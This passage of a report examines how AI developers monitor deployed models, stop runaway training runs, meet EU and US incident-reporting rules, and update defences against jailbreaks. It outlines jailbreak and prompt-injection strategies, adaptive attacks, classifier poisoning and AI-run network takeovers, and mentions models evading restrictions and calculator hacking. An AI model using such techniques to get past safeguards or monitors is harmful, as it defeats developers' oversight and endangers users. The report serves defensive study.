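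The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. The published times for September don't show how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding to stop and how much was spent stopping. If the decision took most of that time, a faster shutdown alone would have saved little, and automatic decisions could save more. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitoring model can now send the stop instruction itself. According to 日本時事新聞, any detected internet access in the research environment now stops the work automatically. Automatic stops would be most useful where false alarms are rare, since each false alarm interrupts legitimate research.

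### Reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its fullest account of the new process, including the safety reviews between stages. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes the reasoning behind each stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. These models may not have finished their safety training. Researchers also run them at a larger scale than customers do, in one case with 10,000 agents working on a single mathematical problem, and nobody checks each action. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation.

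When OpenAI employees start to use a model for real work, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, it tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. It also replays records of past Codex sessions, the kind of simulation that uncovered calculator hacking in retrospect. Staff who use Codex must normally run a tool that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

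Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Internal use therefore provides evidence for the release decision, but employees are a poor substitute for attackers. OpenAI still needs investigations after release to find people who misuse its models across several accounts.

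No published result yet shows whether the stage reviews stop unsafe models. The September incident happened before the November account and tested only the monitoring and isolation. To show whether the reviews work, OpenAI would have to report how many models or safeguards failed a review, what it changed, and what happened after they went ahead.

### How the cases compare

The response times below are not directly comparable, because some faults affected millions of people and others a few research jobs.

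| Case | Setting | First signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public | Early use and user feedback | First fix after about two days, full rollback after about four |
| Emotional reliance and mental health | Public | No single signal | New baseline tests almost six months after OpenAI acknowledged the gap |
| Claude | Public | User complaints | Investigation after about three weeks, first fixes in early September |
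| Long-running model | Internal use | Monitored staff use | Access paused, no dates given |
| Hugging Face | Internal test | A failing service | Security response the next day |
| Outside chatbot | Training | A monitor's alert | Run stopped after about two and a half hours |

How quickly a developer fixed a problem depended heavily on whether it could connect the problem to a recent change. OpenAI had just released one large update to GPT-4o and could withdraw it. Anthropic had three overlapping faults, one of which got worse after a change that seemed unrelated, so it had to work out what to reverse. The GPT-4o faults were also visible in ordinary conversations, while Anthropic's were scattered and inconsistent.

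More tests of the existing kind would not have solved most of these problems. A larger version of OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o would only have measured approval more precisely, and additional tests of its long-running model would still have ended too early. Anthropic's misrouting is a partial exception, since larger and more frequent tests could have detected it if they had gone through the live servers.

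The 2026 suspension and return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a weaker candidate for this list. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* mentions that the US government temporarily restricted access to the model over possible security risks and later lifted the restriction. IBM does not give dates or name the officials who raised the concern. It also does not describe a failure in use, a test that missed one, or a resulting change to Anthropic's process. On that account, the suspension shows government intervention but not how well a developer learns from monitoring.

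The companies also chose what to publish. Users had already noticed the GPT-4o and Claude problems, so the companies could not easily have stayed silent about them. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a failure inside a laboratory. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the choice to the team responsible, but the group is still part of OpenAI.

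There may be many more incidents than the published cases suggest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. But if the number is even roughly right, a handful of detailed accounts cannot show how often OpenAI's monitoring works. Companies may also prefer to write about failures they have already fixed.

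The four outside assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could provide a less selective record. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that their access is narrow. She says only two seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. METR, one of the four, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its work could produce independent evidence on how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

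## What do laws and standards require after release?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of those changes voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and the United States now leave them less choice. Between them, these laws include duties to monitor systems, report incidents to an authority, and reassess a system when it changes.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It also applies to companies based elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties after release apply to two groups. A *high-risk system* either does a sensitive task listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. A *general-purpose model with systemic risk* is one of the most capable models. Any model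 trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to belong to this group.

The retailer would come under the Act when it opens in Poland, but its refund assistant is probably not high-risk. The retailer would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the Act would not require it to monitor refunds or report the eleven improper ones. The European Commission cites an estimate made while the Act was being drafted that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

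These are the main rules as they stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Continuous | None | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
| EU reassessment (Article 43) | Providers of high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Before the modified system goes on sale | Not in practice until December 2027 or August 2028 |
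| EU ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material | Providers of any AI system that can foreseeably make them | Inadequate safeguards | None stated | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| EU incident reports (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, model reports | Developers that sign the Code | Reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or six months pass | Before a deliberate change ships; otherwise a reasonable time | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
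| US change control plans | Medical device makers that choose to have one | A change covered by the plan | Tests before each update | Yes, but optional |
| California | Developers of very large models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of such models | Safety incident | 72 hours | No, starts January 2027 |
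| NIST guidance | Anyone who adopts it | None | None | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Providers need a written plan for this monitoring, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

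Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not require providers to turn monitoring findings into tests. Article 9 comes closer by requiring them to use monitoring data to evaluate new risks and to test a system before it goes on the market. This is a version of the feedback loop from monitoring to testing, but it has no timetable, and Article 9 does not apply yet.

The EU AI Act's main high-risk rules do not yet apply because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* describes the Omnibus as bringing these duties forward, to 2 August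 2026, for a large group of Annex I products. But the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system and set the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. On paper, some providers must therefore already monitor compliance with rules that don't yet apply, and the Omnibus does not resolve this. Regulators may find the duties hard to enforce before the later dates, but a provider whose system had contributed to a death would be unwise to rely on that.

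The Omnibus also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This spares providers from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to avoid large changes, which might include a thorough repair.

A *serious incident* is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. A blocked attack is not a serious incident, however new or clever, and neither is a jailbreak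 that has not yet caused harm.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action "without delay". It must not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A developer that retrains a classifier every few days could easily lose the version that failed, so the pinned copy that engineers use to reproduce an attack can also help the developer comply with this rule.

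A substantial modification of a high-risk system can also require a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system must pass before sale. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider planned the changes and documented them at the first assessment.

### A duty to correct misuse

The new EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent comes closer to requiring a feedback loop. It applies to systems built for that purpose. It also applies if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make such material without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse".

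The Omnibus's explanatory recitals give refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. To judge whether safeguards are adequate, a regulator would compare them with the state of the art and consider known ways around them. An adequate safeguard could therefore become inadequate without any change to the system. Providers must also respond when people get past the safeguards, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. For example, a company cannot patch copies of an open model that users have already downloaded. The recitals also allow for red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, where national law provides a defence for testers, who could otherwise commit a crime by checking whether the safeguards work.

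### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk systems. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more detail for developers that sign it. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, but developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show compliance.

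act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code also requires a *Model Report*, in which the developer explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, much as in a safety case. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment and the update before the change reaches the market. For other causes, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable" time to do so.

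OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, turns these rules and California's into company procedure. It covers four severe risks: hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. As a guide to severity, OpenAI mentions a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Many failures in ordinary use, such as GPT-4o's flattery, would probably fall outside the framework.

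OpenAI will reconsider a Model Report after a serious incident, after further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, or when new uses or integrations materially increase the risk. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

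The exception for unchanged capabilities is a weak point. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards, the model's capabilities are unchanged, but many more people can misuse them. OpenAI's general duty to update a report whose reasoning no longer holds could still cover this case. But somebody at OpenAI would have to decide that the jailbreak was serious enough, because the six-month check alone would not require an update.

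Under OpenAI's incident plan, automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press can alert the company to an incident. Its teams then look for the root cause, contain the harm, work on longer-term fixes and, "if needed", write a retrospective. The plan does not require them to add a regression test and sets no deadline for adding one.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* in a submission. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without submitting again. For devices that use AI, the FDA's 2024 guidance recommends three parts:

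1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the results that it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds 95 per cent of fractures in a test set and wrongly flags no more than 8 per cent of healthy bones. If a retrained version passes, the company can release it immediately. A version that also reads MRI scans would need a new submission.

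This kind of plan suits distribution drift, because the company can foresee that hospitals will buy new scanners. It is less suited to adaptive attackers. If a plan for the retailer's assistant allowed only better detection of white text on receipts, it would not cover detecting a false approval in a photograph, and its fixed acceptance tests would soon be out of date.

The retailer could instead seek approval for a procedure in which it adds variants of every confirmed trick to the test set and then retrains the classifier. The update could ship if it passed the enlarged set and its refusal rate for honest claims was no more than one percentage point above a fixed baseline. These limits would not change as the test set grew. A new tool, or any loosening of a safeguard, would still need a full review. The FDA might not accept a plan this open-ended, since its guidance asks for specific changes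 that the manufacturer can verify. The plan also wouldn't help with an attack that needs a new kind of defence. But it would speed up routine repairs, and the reviewers could judge the procedure before anyone was under pressure.

### US state laws and voluntary guidance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Most kinds of critical incident involve death or injury, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore have to report a finding from monitoring before anyone is hurt. Those with annual revenue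 above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Texas has a narrower law, aimed mostly at AI systems built with intent to cause certain harms. It gives developers a defence if they discover their own violation through red-teaming or user feedback, so they have a reason to look for violations.

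The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends monitoring systems in use and planning for incidents, recovery and changes. Its 2024 companion on generative AI adds advice on red-teaming. Both are voluntary, as is ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. But under Texas law, a developer that substantially follows NIST's generative AI guidance can claim a defence for violations that it finds through internal review.

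### Is there a deadline for new tests?

None of these rules sets a time limit for turning an observed attack into a new test. The firm deadlines are for reporting harm to an authority, and most start only when the developer knows about the harm. Suppose attackers start to exploit a high-risk system on 1 March and the provider learns of serious harm on 22 March. The provider must report it by 6 April and take corrective action without delay. That action might be closing the attackers' accounts, and the next release could still ship without a test for the same attack.

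If a company breaks the EU AI Act, the AI Office can order it to comply by a set deadline and impose daily penalties if it does not. This power covers most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An order could in principle require new tests, but it would come after an investigation, probably long after the attack.

US medical device cybersecurity rules come closest to a general timetable. Manufacturers of internet-connected devices must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. In 2016 guidance, the FDA offered to waive a reporting requirement for manufacturers that told customers about a vulnerability within 30 days, distributed a fix within 60, and met other conditions. Manufacturers must validate the fix but do not have to keep the attack as a permanent test.

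Developers could easily meet a similar deadline for AI tests with tests of little use. The retailer, for example, could add one of the eleven receipts to its regression suite in an afternoon and learn almost nothing about the next false approval. A deadline that started when the developer noticed an attack would also penalize the developers that monitor most carefully. Regulators could instead require developers to record when an attack first appeared in their logs, when they noticed it, and when they had a working test for its variants. The retailer could easily keep such a record, and a regulator could use it to see whether the delays were getting longer.

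## Can defences be updated faster than attackers adapt?

With those dates, the retailer could work out how long attackers were able to get refunds with each trick before a fix went live. Whether the fix came quickly enough depends on how soon attackers find the next trick.

### How long an attack keeps working

Response time runs from the first successful attack until the fix protects every user. Suppose the retailer needs two days:

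| Stage | What the retailer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices refunds without an order lookup | 24 |
| Triage | Decides that the trick is urgent | 2 |
| Repair | Generates variants and retrains its classifier | 4 |
| Validation | Tests the new classifier on old attacks and honest claims | 6 |
| Rollout | Moves customers to the new classifier in steps | 12 |

Instant retraining would save only four of those 48 hours, while noticing the refunds in half the time would save 12. Detection is also the hardest stage to time, because it starts with a successful attack that nobody noticed. The retailer can date it only by searching its old logs once it knows what to look for. Detection can also take far longer than a day. Anthropic began investigating the August 2025 faults in Claude about three weeks after the first one appeared.

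Now suppose that attackers start looking for a new trick when the old one stops working, and that they need *A* days on average to find it. The new trick then works for *D* days on average, until the retailer's fix is out. Each cycle lasts *D* + *A* days, so the share of the time in which some attack works is

*D* / (*D* + *A*).

| Response time (*D*) | Time to the next attack (*A*) | Share of time exposed |
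|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 days | 17% |
| Half a day | 10 days | 5% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 67% |

The retailer reduces its exposure by more than two thirds if it cuts its response time from two days to half a day. But if attackers become ten times faster and the retailer still takes two days, its exposure quadruples. It would then have to respond in about five hours to bring exposure back to 17 per cent.

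Anthropic forecasts that potent public jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By the same formula, this forecast holds only if attackers take at least four to nine times as long to find the next jailbreak as the company takes to respond to the last one. If a response takes ten days, finding the next jailbreak must take at least 40 to 90 days.

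### What the model leaves out

Real attackers work in parallel and look for new attacks while earlier ones still work. Ten independent groups that each need ten days to find an attack will together find about one a day. If discoveries arrive at random, *A* days apart on average, and the retailer takes *D* days to block each attack, the share of time with at least one working attack is 1 − e^(−*D*/*A*). With one discovery a day, a two-day response leaves the retailer exposed 86 per cent of the time, and a half-day response 39 per cent.

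Undetected attacks raise the true average of *D* but don't appear in the developer's figures. Say the retailer stops nine out of ten attacks after two days, but the tenth works unnoticed for 60 days. The average is then 7.8 days, and if *A* is ten days, the retailer is exposed 44 per cent of the time. An analyst who averages only the attacks the retailer noticed would calculate 17 per cent.

The model also treats *D* and *A* as independent, although a hasty fix can shorten both. Suppose a text filter takes six hours to ship and attackers get round it in 12 hours. The retailer is exposed a third of the time. If it instead spends two days on a classifier that holds for 20 days, it is exposed 9 per cent of the time. The slower fix is better here because it covers more than the wording that prompted it.

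Finally, the formula measures time but not harm. Its result is the same whether one person knows the trick or ten thousand do, and whether each success costs £100 or reveals every customer's address.

### Building for frequent updates

Antivirus companies have had to keep up with adapting attackers for decades, and some AI security teams have borrowed their methods. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) assume that no known defence can prevent every new attack on a language model. They compare protecting AI systems to protecting against malware, where monitoring, several layers of defence and quick updates limit the damage but don't guarantee immunity.

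The system has three parts. A threat intelligence system collects emerging attacks and turns them into protections. A data platform gathers and enriches the information, and helps with monitoring and with running the detection models. A release platform ships new detections quickly and safely, without interrupting customers' work. The process also produces training data for later versions of the detectors.

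Swanda and colleagues observe that earlier research mostly tested single detection models, not whole systems designed to keep changing. This matters because a better detector does not shorten a day's delay in triage or a week's wait for a release slot. The retailer could save more time by releasing its classifier separately from the rest of the assistant than by buying faster hardware to train it.

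A platform like this shortens *D*. Its effect on *A* depends on whether each update also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, which Peng and colleagues set out to measure.

### Learning from one example: RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues published RapidResponseBench in 2024, and its models are now old. It is still the most direct test of how much protection a developer can get from a handful of observed jailbreaks. It uses six attack strategies, each with a variant that the defences never see in advance:

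| Strategy | How it works, in outline | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites a request until it succeeds | Adds translated and misspelled words |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside another task | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a further instruction |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of bad answers | Uses more examples |
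| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The researchers ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to obtain examples for the defences. They tested the same strategies on 100 other requests and the variants on another 100, so a defence could not succeed by memorizing requests.

Each defence saw only a few successful attacks per strategy. A language model then generated up to 1,000 similar attacks from them, the jailbreak proliferation described earlier. The five defences used this material in different ways:

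- *Regex* had a language model write text patterns that block matching prompts.
- *Guard Fine-tuning* retrained the classifier that screens prompts.
- *Embedding* trained a simpler classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
- *Guard Few-shot* showed the screening classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- *Defense Prompt* added a generated safety reminder to the user's message.

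Guard Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on new attempts with the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent on the unseen variants, averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models. Regex also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but lost much more of its effect on the variants. This fits the earlier contrast between a text filter and a classifier, since a pattern written for one code will usually miss another.

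Most of the improvement came from the generated attacks. With Guard Fine-tuning but no generated attacks, the average attack success rate across both test sets was about 12 per cent, and adding 1,000 generated attacks per strategy reduced it to about 1.3 per cent. Using a stronger model to write the attacks helped less. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by roughly 40 per cent, and not every stronger model lowered it further.

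The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts from WildChat. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady on the training data. They warn that part of the result probably comes from the classifier fitting to WildChat, which also supplied harmless training examples. A company with very different traffic would need to test the classifier on its own harmless prompts to learn whether refusals would rise as little.

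### Why the benchmark does not settle the contest

RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes. Peng and colleagues also assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. The benchmark therefore does not test detection, which accounts for 24 hours of the retailer's two-day response.

The researchers also chose the variants themselves, and nobody tried the retrained classifiers and then looked for a way past them. Such an attempt might have worked, since many-shot jailbreaking failed against the original screening classifier until the researchers made a small change to it. *JailbreaksOverTime* follows attacks over ten months, but its attackers don't respond to the detector either.

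Attackers can also overcome a 93.6 per cent reduction in their success rate by making more attempts. If attempts are independent, they need about 16 times as many. Half an hour of typing by hand becomes eight hours, and many people will give up, but an attacker using a program mostly just pays more.

Peng and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. They write that attackers who learn how a rapid-response system works may be able to design attacks around it. They also set out conditions under which the approach would reduce real misuse:

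- **Detection.** The developer has to find a new jailbreak before malicious people exploit it. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean well, use methods similar to the attackers', and have a reason to report what they find, such as a reward.
- **Response.** The developer needs clear procedures and largely automated testing and release. The repair must also work on attacks harder than the six in the benchmark.
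- **Severity.** Each failure should do little harm, or the harm should require long use of a jailbroken model. It also helps if people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, like making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous, because the developer then gets a warning.

### When attackers respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tests defences against attackers who adapt, including two that counter prompt injection by changing the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. The paper reports success rates as low as 1 per cent for a standard set of fixed attacks, but more than 95 per cent for an attacker who adapted to each defence. Human testers also broke both defences, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on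 Prompt Sandwiching.

A developer who relied on the fixed attacks would therefore have underestimated the success rate by a factor of nearly 100. The problem goes beyond these two defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attackers bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and other work in which they bypassed all eight defences tested against indirect prompt injection. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), adaptive attacks reduced the share of jailbreaks caught by existing detectors to almost zero.

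These experiments favour attackers in some ways. The detector tests assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which few outsiders have. A company can also close an account that sends hundreds of suspicious prompts, although a determined attacker can open more. Some defences remain effective against attackers who adapt, as the earlier experiments with activation consistency training showed.

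More importantly, the adaptive tests keep the defence fixed while the attacks change, and RapidResponseBench updates the defence against fixed attacks. In a live service, both can change. If the retailer updates its classifier every week, an attack that took five days to find may work for only two days before the next update. To predict the outcome, we need to know how much work each new attack takes.

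### How much work an attack takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this more systematically than anyone else. Its experts act as attackers and time how long they take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the experts found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

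An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading system to help with biological misuse. Doing the same with another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a jailbreak that nobody had used before. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That increase is good news, but seven hours is about one working day. If the developer needs between one and ten days to respond, as Anthropic expects for many classifier adjustments, the formula gives an exposure of 50 to 91 per cent. This range applies only to attackers as skilled as AISI's experts, and only if every new jailbreak takes them as long as that one. The second assumption is doubtful. Later jailbreaks could take longer, because a good repair may block the whole approach and leave the experts with fewer ideas, or they could take less time,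 because the experts would already know the system better.

Safeguards against biological misuse have some of the best results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that getting past them took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers can apply their strictest classifiers to the most dangerous subjects, and people have fewer legitimate reasons to ask for help with a pathogen than with a computer network. A retailer that relies on its model supplier's safeguards should not assume that work on bioweapons will also protect its refund process from abuse.

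Developers have also found it hard to guard against the use of their models for hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI rolled out several updates to its safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Until someone repeats the attack on the final version, the date of a fix shows only when the developer believes it solved the problem.

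### Automated search

Expert hours will become a poorer measure of the effort an attack takes as attackers automate the work. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has measured the cost of attacks in dollars. Its researchers built a tool to combine more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had helped to design against each of four models, in five areas of risk, including chemical weapons and hacking. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

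According to the group's own announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the results differed by more than a hundredfold:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Human skill still helped. The combinations that experts helped design produced 385 of the universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from half as many attempts as the random search.

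The zero success counts are encouraging evidence that the feedback loop works, since every technique in the collection was public and a developer could have turned each one into a regression test. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum and notes that attackers can move to whichever model is easiest to break. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 1,500 attempts is still consistent with as many as about one in 500 combinations working. The test also provides little evidence about new techniques. In 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, against which more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one complete success.

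An automated attacker changes the model by reducing *A* and by letting anyone who can pay run many attacks in parallel. Developers can also automate their side, but validation and rollout are harder to speed up than search. A developer that ships a bad classifier turns away real customers, while an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

### Keeping attackers out of the training data

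*Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can corrupt a classifier when a developer retrains it on their submissions. A developer that retrains on attacks as they arrive to save time therefore needs to know where its data came from, check it before use, and be able to undo an update.

*Provenance* is the record of an example's origin. For each example, the retailer should store the account, the date, how it arrived (live traffic, an outside report or its own testers) and who or what labelled it. It should also link each generated variant to the original. One submission can become 1,000 training examples, and an engineer who later distrusts the submission would need those links to find them. The retailer might also limit the share of the training set that comes from any one account or group of related accounts.

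The retailer should review both the new data and the resulting classifier. Before training, a member of staff can read a sample of the new examples, particularly the unusual ones. Afterwards, the retailer can compare the old and new classifiers on a fixed test set that no outsider has contributed to. It should look at the results separately for each type of document and customer, because the average over all claims may hardly move even if the new classifier has started to reject every warranty form in Polish.

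If the retailer restores the old classifier but leaves the bad examples in the training pool, the next retraining will bring the fault back. The retailer therefore has to save the exact dataset behind each version, remove the suspect submission and its variants, and retrain without them. The old classifier does not stop the new attack, so in the meantime the retailer can send late refund requests to staff.

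If reviewing the data adds a day to a half-day response, and attackers need ten days to adapt, exposure rises from 5 to 13 per cent. The retailer can avoid most of that increase by having an engineer write a narrow rule that blocks the new trick at once. The rule doesn't have to wait for the review because it isn't trained on customers' submissions. The retailer can then retrain the classifier once the data have passed review.

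### When one success is enough

Faster repair reduces harm in proportion to the time saved only when the harm builds up gradually. If a trick costs the retailer £900 a day, cutting the response from two days to half a day saves £1,350. If the trick instead gets the assistant to reveal the whole customer database, the first success does all the damage, and fixing it that afternoon helps those customers no more than fixing it a week later.

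If defenders take half a day to respond and there are ten days between attacks, a system is exposed about 5 per cent of the time, or about 17 days a year. If somebody able and willing to cause a disaster comes along once in every ten exposed days, the expected number of disasters is 1.7 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 82 per cent. This level of exposure would be unacceptable for a disaster, although it would be excellent for refund fraud.

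Developers of the most capable models reply that severe harm takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder the attempt. For serious hacking, it estimates that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises steeply.

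In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitors flagged 80.6 per cent of risky cyber cases. If misses at that rate were independent, an attacker who needed five risky answers would escape every flag only about 0.03 per cent of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because a prompt that evades a monitor once is likely to evade it again, and a universal jailbreak by definition keeps working. OpenAI therefore concentrates more on universal jailbreaks than on those that work for a single task.

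The argument also depends on how long the steps take, and for hacking that time is shrinking. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

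AISI ran this experiment with safeguards switched off and no human defenders watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Even so, if a jailbreak gave someone full use of such a model, the attack could be over in less than a day, and a repair that took two days would come too late. Against a threat like this, a monitor that can stop the session while it is running would be more useful than a quick patch to the classifier.

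### The optimistic and the sceptical view

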